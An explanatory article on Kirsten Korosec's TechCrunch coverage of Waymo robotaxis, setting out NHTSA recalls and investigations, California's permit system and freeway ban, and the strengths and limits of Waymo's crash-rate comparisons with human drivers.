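# Kirsten Korosec's reporting on Waymo: recalls, investigations, safety data and expansion

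## Korosec's work and how robotaxis are regulated

Kirsten Korosec is the transportation editor of TechCrunch, an American news site about technology companies and startups, and writes its weekly newsletter, TechCrunch Mobility. She covers the technology and business of transportation, including Waymo, which runs robotaxis (taxis with no human driver in the vehicle). Much of the reporting on Waymo relies on official records such as crash reports, defect investigations, recalls and state permits. Some of the terms in those records do not mean what a general reader would expect.

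Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Passengers order a car through an app and ride with the driver's seat empty. The sensors and software that drive the car make up the automated driving system (ADS). Waymo has two generations of it in service, the fifth on the Jaguar I-Pace and the sixth on the Ojai, an electric vehicle from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. By August 2026 Waymo was putting its cars into 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and in November the company reported more than half a million trips a week. The latest indication of fleet size is a recall of 3,871 vehicles, which Waymo filed after its cars drove into freeway construction zones in the spring (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Korosec (2026) reported a similar figure, nearly 4,000, in mid-May in *The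 $12B man, and the AI skills arms race comes for automotive*.

Korosec has worked at TechCrunch since 2018. Before that, according to Roush in *TechCrunch promotes Korosec to transportation editor*, she spent five and a half years at CBS Interactive and its business site BNET, freelanced for outlets including The Verge and MIT's Technology Review, and covered cars, energy and technology for Fortune from March 2014. She has co-hosted Equity, TechCrunch's podcast on startups, and co-founded the Autonocast, a podcast on automated driving that has recently added robotics. In April 2026 she was still presenting the Autonocast as her own show, and in May she was still writing the newsletter.

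Korosec's colleague Sean O'Kane, a senior reporter, writes much of TechCrunch's coverage of Waymo, and the newsletter often includes his findings. In the issue of 27 March 2026, for example, Korosec summarized his reporting on police officers and other first responders having to move stuck Waymo cars, and credited him for it.

### Where she reports and where she gives an opinion

Korosec covers transportation mainly through news stories, newsletter analysis and interviews. The news stories contain the least opinion. In February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal that would in effect have legalized robotaxis in the state outside New York City. TechCrunch ran the story on 19 February and summarized it in the next day's newsletter. Korosec described the proposal and quoted Hochul's spokesperson, Sean Butler, who told her that the support "was not there to advance this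 proposal." She did not say whether she thought the governor was right.

The newsletter's opening item mixes reporting with opinion. In the same February issue, it covered remote assistance, the staff who answer a robotaxi's queries or suggest a path from a distance. At a Senate hearing, Waymo's chief safety officer had disclosed that some of these workers are in the Philippines, and Senator Ed Markey had criticized the company for it. Korosec first reported, from Waymo's blog post and its letter to Markey, that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time and that they respond to requests from the driving system but do not drive the cars. She compared this with a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which works out to roughly one agent for every 43 cars. She then switched to the first person to give her opinion, writing that she had "argued for years" that companies in this field should explain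 such work better and concluding that "mystery breeds mistrust." It is less clear whether an earlier phrase, that very few workers were "monitoring" many robotaxis, is reporting or opinion, since Waymo says the agents wait for requests from the cars.

The opinions in an interview mostly belong to the person interviewed, and Korosec's judgment lies in what she asks and selects. In March 2026 she interviewed RJ Scaringe, the head of the electric carmaker Rivian, in Austin. The published extracts quote him at length on why industrial robots need good hands more than they need to do back flips. Korosec told readers she found these comments particularly interesting, but she did not argue for them. She also reported a pause that a transcript would have left out. When she asked whether he planned to spin out more companies, he waited a very long time before answering, "Probably not."

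### "A little bird"

Most issues of the newsletter include "A little bird," an item with tips from unnamed insiders. Korosec has described it as "my insidery bits curated just for you." The item needs more careful reading than the rest because readers cannot judge the source.

In the item of 27 March 2026, a person close to Uber told Korosec that a Waymo takes up to 30% longer than a human driver to reach a destination, because the car is cautious and tends to avoid difficult maneuvers such as unprotected left turns (turns across oncoming traffic without a green arrow). Based on her own rides, Korosec added that Waymo's cars can make such turns, but she thought it plausible that they avoid them. The claim is specific enough to test and worth testing, but it is weak evidence of actual trip times. It comes from one person, doesn't specify a city, time of day or number of trips, and gives only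 a maximum, when an average would be more useful. The source's connection to Uber also matters, because Uber offers Waymo rides in a few cities and has invested in several of Waymo's competitors.

She and O'Kane appear to filter what they print. On 3 April 2026 the item reported that there was nothing that week "that we have been able to verify." Some tips have proved correct. On 17 April Korosec wrote, from one tip and documents that O'Kane had found, that a San Francisco startup working on a driverless truck without a cab was about to announce its first funding. Within days the company, Humble Robotics, announced it had raised $24 million. Other tips have needed adjusting. After she reported that the design firm LoveFrom had worked with a team at Rivian, more sources came forward, and in TechCrunch's *The cost of Waymo* she clarified that the firm had played no part in the user interface.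 A tip from a single source is therefore less reliable than ordinary reporting unless documents back it or the company later confirms it.

### How a vehicle defect becomes a recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, does not approve cars before they go on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the agency acts later if evidence of a defect appears. Vehicles that do not meet the standards need an exemption. Korosec reported in March 2026 that Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel, could not operate it commercially until NHTSA granted one. Waymo's Jaguars have ordinary controls and do not need an exemption.

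Evidence about robotaxis often begins with a crash report. NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021 and since amended, requires companies to report crashes in which an ADS was engaged at the time or in the 30 seconds before. They must report serious crashes within days and can report many lesser ones monthly. Companies must report regardless of fault, so Waymo may have to file a report even when another driver hits its car from behind at a red light. The number of reports therefore does not measure how often the software made a mistake. The companies also write the reports themselves and can ask the agency to keep parts confidential. In May 2026, TechCrunch learned from newly unredacted reports that Tesla robotaxis had crashed at least twice while a remote worker was driving them.

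If crash reports, complaints or other information point to a possible defect, NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of an investigation. Its staff ask the company for data and explanations and try to determine how often the problem occurs and how dangerous it is. They may then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed study that can include the agency's own tests and inspections. If the staff find a safety defect, NHTSA can ask the company to recall the vehicles and, if the company refuses, can eventually order a recall.

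A recall starts when a company reports a safety defect to NHTSA. The company must file the report within five working days of deciding that the defect exists, and must describe the defect, the vehicles or equipment affected and the remedy. The remedy must be free to the owner. For a conventional car, it is usually a new part or a repair at a dealer. For a software recall, it is an update or an operating restriction, such as keeping the cars off certain roads.

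Few cases go through all of these stages. In a March 2026 item about Tesla, Korosec described the engineering analysis as a required step before NHTSA tells a company to issue a recall. That requirement applies to recalls the agency demands, and a company can file one on its own well before then. When NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in October 2025 into how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses, Waymo announced a recall within about two months. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo kept the service running, although school authorities in Texas had asked it to suspend operations in their districts. NHTSA may also keep an investigation open after a recall to examine whether the remedy works.

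### Why the recall often comes after the fix

Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, followed two minor collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. Waymo's automated driving system wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and one Waymo hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

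According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the company told NHTSA about the collisions on 15 December, began installing corrected software on 20 December, and had updated the whole fleet by 12 January. It spoke with the agency's staff four more times between December and February before filing the recall report. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the report, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), is dated 14 February and refers to a recall that "will be conducted," although Waymo had finished the repair a month earlier.

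Waymo cited the notice's purpose to explain why the update began before the filing. A recall normally tells owners that their vehicle needs a repair, but Waymo owned all the cars concerned, so the notice served to inform the public of an update already under way. It covered the software that had been on the fleet at the time of the two collisions. Waymo also presented the filing as a sign of how seriously it took safety and openness. A company that can update every car from its own depots has no reason to leave a known fault on the road while it prepares a filing. The recall was voluntary in the sense that NHTSA did not order it, but a company must still disclose a safety defect once it has identified one, and Waymo's own post acknowledged its legal obligations.

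Headlines about such recalls are easy to misread. Shepardson (2024), in *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error*, reported that all of the vehicles were in Waymo's possession and already had the update. The ride service never stopped, though a reader might picture 444 cars going back to a garage. The vehicles also shared a single software fault, which the number can make look like hundreds of separate ones. For the same reason, a later recall with a larger number may only reflect a larger fleet.

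The word "recall" can also reassure readers too much, because they may assume that an update has solved the problem when sometimes it has only reduced it. When Waymo recalled its fleet in May 2026 over flooded roads, Korosec noted that the company had not fully solved how its cars behave there. For any software recall, the date of the update and what it changed are more informative than the number of vehicles.

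### Who regulates what in California

NHTSA regulates the safety of vehicles and their equipment. States decide whether a company may run driverless cars on public roads and whether it may charge passengers. California divides these decisions between two agencies.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) controls the testing and deployment of autonomous vehicles. A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy. Rules that the DMV approved in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver, six had a permit to test without one, and only Waymo had a permit for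 driverless deployment.

The new rules also let police cite a robotaxi company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. In her issue of 1 May 2026, Korosec wrote that the notice did not appear to carry a fine. She reported that industry insiders considered the data more useful to the regulator than a fine would be, but asked, "Why not both?"

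The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger service. Its rules build on the DMV's permits and set separate requirements for pilot rides without fares and for paid rides (CPUC, 2026). On 21 November 2025 the DMV enlarged Waymo's operational design domain, the places and conditions in which the system may drive, to include San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo had previously been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north and mainly to the city of Los Angeles in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo then asked the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area. The CPUC (2026) approved the plan on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision. Aere (2026), in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, described this as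 the final approval for service in San Diego. Reports that California has "approved" a Waymo expansion may refer to either decision, and after the DMV's alone the company may still be months away from full service.

The DMV can also take permission away. Cruise, formerly Waymo's main competitor, lost both its deployment permit and its permit for driverless testing. The DMV has restricted Waymo more narrowly. On 11 November 2026, after further incidents in construction zones, it barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways but not from surface streets. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). The order applies only in California; Waymo itself chose to pause freeway rides in its other markets. The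 company had already filed a federal recall over the earlier construction-zone incidents, but the DMV could still act because it judges for itself whether the cars are safe enough for the state's roads.

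## Recalls and federal investigations

Waymo filed eight recalls with NHTSA between February 2024 and November 2026. The first six rows of this table come from the company's filings. The last two come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), which cites the recall documents, and from Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

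| Filed | Vehicles | Triggering events | Stated cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two Waymos hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix on 11 December 2023 | Software wrongly predicted the path of a vehicle under tow at an angle | Software update, 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 |
| June 2024 | 672 | A Waymo hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024 | Software gave the pole a low "damage score"; the map lacked a hard road edge beside it | Software and map updates, complete by 6 June 2024 |
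| May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, December 2022 to December 2024 | Faults in how the system detected barriers or responded to them | Software update, 7 November to 26 December 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed stopped school buses; 12 citations, no collisions | After an August 2025 software release, cars moved off because the system judged that they were blocking the bus | Software update, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
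| May 2026 | 3,791 | An empty Waymo drove on after detecting floodwater on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026 | On faster roads, a car may slow for deep water but not stop | Weather and map restrictions from 20 April; final remedy still in development at filing |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026 | Software put avoiding other hazards first, or failed to recognize the zone | Software update, 16 to 29 June 2026, and operational changes |
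| November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes, 1 October to 9 November 2026 | In "unusual circumstances" a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving | No driverless freeway trips; final remedy in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | A collision after something briefly obstructed an officer directing traffic | Inadequate response to manual directions at intersections | Software update, complete by 6 November 2026 |

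Press reports give different vehicle counts for the November recalls. Rivers gives 4,488 for each recall, apparently the entire driverless fleet, including both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871. That number probably came from the June recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles, all of them fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway trips.

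The causes in the table are Waymo's own diagnoses. In all six filings, Waymo left the cause field of NHTSA's recall form, the Part 573 report, blank or marked it "not reported". Its explanations appear in the defect descriptions instead, and some give little detail. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes precisely how the towed pickup sat behind the tow truck, but not why the software mispredicted its path.

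Waymo had already updated every affected car before each of its first four recalls, but three of its four recalls in 2026 came before it had installed a final fix. The first of these three was the flooding recall. Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it had restricted operations on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. NHTSA acknowledged the filing but told Waymo to amend it with a description of the missing final remedy.

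Korosec's remark in May that Waymo had not fully solved the problem was therefore accurate and a useful addition to the filing. Waymo had written that all affected vehicles "have received the interim remedy," which a reader could easily take for a repair. The restrictions made it less likely that a car would meet deep water on a fast road, but they did not change how the car would respond if it did.

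### Gates, chains and investigation PE24016

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24016) of Waymo's fifth-generation system on 13 May 2024. The agency had 22 reports, of which 17 were collisions from Waymo's mandatory crash reports and five were other incidents from public sources. It knew of no injuries. The opening summary, NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), describes cars hitting gates, chains and parked vehicles, driving in lanes with oncoming traffic and entering construction zones.

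Ten days later NHTSA wrote to Waymo about nine more incidents. Six came from posts and videos online, according to the list in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024). In one, a Waymo in Phoenix repeatedly left its lane while following a towed tree. The agency wrote that several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid." A car that drives on the wrong side of the road without hitting anything does not generate a crash report, so investigators may depend on bystanders' videos to learn of such incidents.

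One of the nine was the utility-pole collision, which had happened only two days before the letter. It led to Waymo's second recall, and the company's explanation was unusually specific. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
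- The perception system gave it a low damage score, apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
- It lay in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else stood nearby that the car would have avoided.

In June 2024 NHTSA broadened the inquiry. Its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) covered any similar incident that Waymo knew of, including unauthorized driving in construction zones and failures to obey people directing traffic. By the end the agency had 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Much of the rise from 22 to 367 probably reflects the broader definition and NHTSA's demand for Waymo's internal records, so it is not evidence that the cars were driving worse.

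The May 2025 recall resulted from this investigation. NHTSA had asked about seven collisions with gates or chains, and Waymo then told it about nine more. Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that it had already identified the problem and was working on updates when the investigation began. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was rolling out the main update, which it finished installing on 26 December. Waymo claimed only that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

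Waymo's Safety Board, the internal body that decides on recalls, approved this recall on 1 May 2025, four months after the update was complete. In the meantime, the company was discussing with NHTSA how to compare the risks of automated vehicles. The recall put the repair on the public record but brought no new software. NHTSA closed PE24016 that July, after 14 months, without further action. Shepardson (2025), in *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, reported that the agency cited the utility-pole and gate recalls and its own analysis of the data.

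The closure meant NHTSA saw no need to take this case further, but it did not establish that Waymo had corrected every behavior on the agency's list. In 2026, Waymo filed recalls over two of those behaviors: entering construction zones and responding poorly to people directing traffic.

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

NHTSA's school bus investigation began with a single media report from Atlanta. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo came out of a side street to the right of a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off, turned, and passed the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened the case on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and it thought similar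 incidents had very likely already happened.

The school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymos were illegally passing its buses. At least five more violations followed, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. NHTSA sent Waymo a list of questions on 3 December, and Korosec reported on them the next day. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked when a car, or a remote assistance worker, could decide to pass a stopped school bus, and whether Waymo believed its approach was legal. It also asked for citations, correspondence from school districts and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped bus. Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to reply.

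According to the filing, Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December, the day before NHTSA sent that letter. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, announced the recall after the letter. The investigation had already been open for more than six weeks when the board decided, and may well have influenced the decision.

The fault came from a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the way. The feature was older, but the behavior appeared only after this release reached most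 of the fleet in mid-September.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October the company decided to issue a correction outside its normal release schedule, and it installed the correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, the last of them on 14 November. Some cars had not yet received the correction by then, so the date alone does not show whether it failed.

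Later evidence shows more clearly that violations continued after the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy works, covering nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations in question occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. NHTSA has yet to establish why. The original fault may have persisted in some situations, or the cars may have passed buses for other reasons, such as failing to recognize a stop arm. The 2025 filing described only one way a Waymo could break the law around a school bus, and fixing it would not necessarily prevent other kinds of violations.

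### From construction zones to the freeway ban

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Popa. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone in Phoenix. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to keep its operations better informed about closures.

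On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into active construction lanes. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. Waymo again restricted freeway driving.

The 13 entries had more than one cause. Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the Phoenix cars had failed to recognize the ramp closure signs. In the Bay Area, the system had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. A better list of planned closures could help when cars miss closure signs, but it would not stop a car from steering between cones to avoid another hazard.

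Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on a recall a week later. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, while the update was still reaching the rest of the fleet, and gradually restored passenger rides from late July.

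The problem returned in the fall. Rivers, citing the recall documents, counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The DMV singled out two events. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

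The DMV's freeway ban took effect on 11 November, after the department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the incursions had recurred "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions" after the May incidents. The repetition mattered as much as the individual events because Waymo had already changed its software and told regulators that it had acted.

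Waymo replied that the incidents on Highway 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway driving. This reply addresses the harm already done but not the DMV's main concern, the danger to workers if cars kept entering the zones. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered driverless freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin before pausing them nationwide. Nusca reported that Waymo continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

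Waymo filed its two latest recalls on 19 November. Its only measure for closed freeway lanes was an interim one, keeping driverless cars off the freeway. Going into December, California's ban remained in force and Waymo was still working on a final remedy. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether the June update failed at its intended task or the cars met kinds of closure that it did not cover. The difference matters for the DMV's decision because a failed update would call for a better repair, while closures outside its scope would call for a much wider range of tests.

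### The child struck in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, suffered minor injuries. The company told NHTSA the same day. The agency opened an investigation on 28 January, and the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, opened another.

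Waymo said a human driver would have hit the child harder. Testing that claim requires the car's speed, when the child became visible, and an assumption about how quickly a person would have braked. NHTSA's public account, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), contains no speeds or timings, so outsiders could not use it to check the claim.

Even if correct, the claim covers only part of NHTSA's investigation, because a car can brake faster than a human driver and still have approached too quickly. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared, given the school, the other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. It is also examining what the Waymo did after the impact.

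### Why the filings do not give a failure rate

Recall filings and investigations can establish that a specific failure happened and, if the company explains it, what caused it, but they are much less useful for estimating how often it happens. For example, the 13 construction-zone entries come without a count of the freeway miles Waymo's cars drove or the construction zones they passed correctly.

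Citations per mile are a misleading measure of how often Waymo's cars illegally pass stopped school buses. Waymo received the 12 school bus citations over about seven weeks, when its cars were covering roughly two million miles a week. That is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles involved no school bus, and a car that passed one illegally would not always receive a citation. A more useful measure would divide all illegal passes by the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, which is why NHTSA asked Waymo for that number.

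## Waymo's safety data and what it leaves out

Waymo's recall filings don't say how many miles its cars have driven, but the company voluntarily publishes that figure with its crash data. Its safety data page compares the crash rate of its driverless cars with a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers crash on comparable roads. Waymo reported 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles for all five areas combined.

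| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports it must file under the Standing General Order, regardless of fault. It bases the benchmark on police records and traffic estimates from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury benchmark on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes involving airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons slightly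 less favorable to its cars.

The newest peer-reviewed study behind the page covers about a fifth of the current mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, sorts crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types. It is Waymo's own research, published in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025. According to Semafor's *Waymo's driverless vehicles outperform humans on safety* (2025), the study found 92% fewer pedestrian injuries, 82% fewer injuries to cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96% fewer collisions between vehicles at intersections. The figures through June 2026 are much the same.

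### How Waymo calculates a reduction

Each percentage comes from one formula:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crash rate ÷ benchmark rate)

Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo had 15 collisions between vehicles at intersections in which someone was hurt. Human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. That is 0.055 per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 96%.

Waymo's advantage is much smaller in rear-end crashes. It had 88 that caused injuries, 48% fewer than the benchmark of 169. These make up almost half of its roughly 180 injury crashes. Waymo's cars seldom hit the vehicle in front, but their software can do less to prevent other drivers from hitting them from behind.

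Anyone repeating the calculation has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles, and the benchmark includes the mileage of both. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo's rate counts its vehicles, so comparing it with the lower number would make its cars look much worse than they are.

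### What an outside study found

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar result by a different method. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human crash counts, while the IIHS researchers removed minor crashes from the automated-vehicle counts. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police.

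Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met or might have met this test over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

The agreement is good evidence because the two benchmarks are far apart. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS puts it at 1.49. Each study adjusted one side of its comparison to match the other, and the ratios were nearly equal. Results for single cities depend more on the method. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 and the IIHS's is 1.27, probably in large part because Waymo gives more weight to dense neighborhoods. Waymo calculates that its cars had 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, while the IIHS calculates about 76% fewer.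 In Austin, the IIHS found a slightly higher rate of police-reportable crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

The IIHS study still depends on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that such descriptions can mislead. Jang had a language model read reports from all the companies that file them. In 26 crashes, the coded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model recognized only seven of these from the written descriptions. People may read more carefully, but they work from the same text. The IIHS study also ends in 2024, and Waymo's cars have driven more than four-fifths of their miles since then.

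### Objections and Waymo's replies

Critics can point out that the benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. It also cites a study it conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer vehicles seem to explain little of the difference. This comparison does not show how Waymo would fare against sober, attentive drivers, since people also drive new cars drunk. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but warn that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a system safe.

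The mix of roads is harder to correct for. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The two groups clearly drove on different kinds of streets, but without mileage for each speed limit the researchers could not calculate how much this mattered. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven few miles on them, so the results do not cover freeways, where its cars entered construction zones and where California has since banned them.

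Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because fewer people can get hurt. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS's 64 crashes had nobody inside. Jang estimated that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. That estimate covers how often crashes cause injury rather than how often they happen, and it includes other companies' vehicles. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The 82% reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment strongly supports this reply, because empty seats cannot explain it.

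Waymo responds to the objection that it is evaluating its own safety by saying that independent reviewers examined its methods and that anyone can download its data. Researchers can match its crashes to the federal reports, and NHTSA can investigate if reports seem to be missing. The mileage is harder to check because no federal rule requires companies to report it. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month and location. Waymo still publishes far more than its competitors, which release little or no mileage data.

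A larger gap is that the page counts only crashes. If a Waymo illegally passes a school bus, enters a closed lane or blocks an ambulance without touching anything, the page includes the miles it drove but not the mistake. The page also combines data from every software version Waymo has used without a driver. A fault that appears in one release, as the school bus fault did in August 2025, could be hard to detect among years of earlier driving data, even if it caused crashes.

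### Why deaths are harder to judge

US roads averaged 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. At that rate, there would be about 2.2 deaths in 200 million miles and about three in Waymo's 271.3 million. These numbers are too small for a firm comparison, because a fleet with exactly the average risk would have about a 5% chance of no deaths over 271.3 million miles and about a 20% chance of no more than one.

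The national average is also a poor match, because it counts people killed on all kinds of roads. A better comparison counts each vehicle involved in a fatal crash, whoever was at fault. In the IIHS study, human drivers in Waymo's areas had 4,895 of these involvements over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, a rate raised by counting a fatal collision between two cars twice. At this rate, human drivers would have about six involvements over Waymo's mileage. The estimate is rough because the cities and years do not match exactly, but it shows how much the choice of benchmark affects the comparison.

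Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving automated vehicles in the federal reports for July 2021 to December 2024. Human drivers would have had about one over the distance Waymo drove in that period. Waymo combines later fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes, and its figures imply about three crashes in that category through June 2026. Any of them could have been fatal, and there may be other fatal crashes for which Waymo could not obtain a police report. Even three fatal crashes would be fewer than the six expected from human drivers, but if Waymo's fatal crash rate were the same as theirs, it would still have three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance.

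Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths. It points instead to simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful for studying known kinds of crashes, but they cannot reveal new kinds that automated cars might cause.

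### Korosec's interview with Mawakana

Korosec interviewed Waymo's co-CEO, Tekedra Mawakana, at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco in October 2025. According to The Independent, she asked what would happen if robotaxis reduced traffic deaths overall but a Waymo was directly involved in a fatal crash: "Will society accept that?" Mawakana did not think such a crash would threaten the company's survival. Korosec treated the overall safety benefit as a hypothesis, which is fair because the comparison would involve few deaths on either side.

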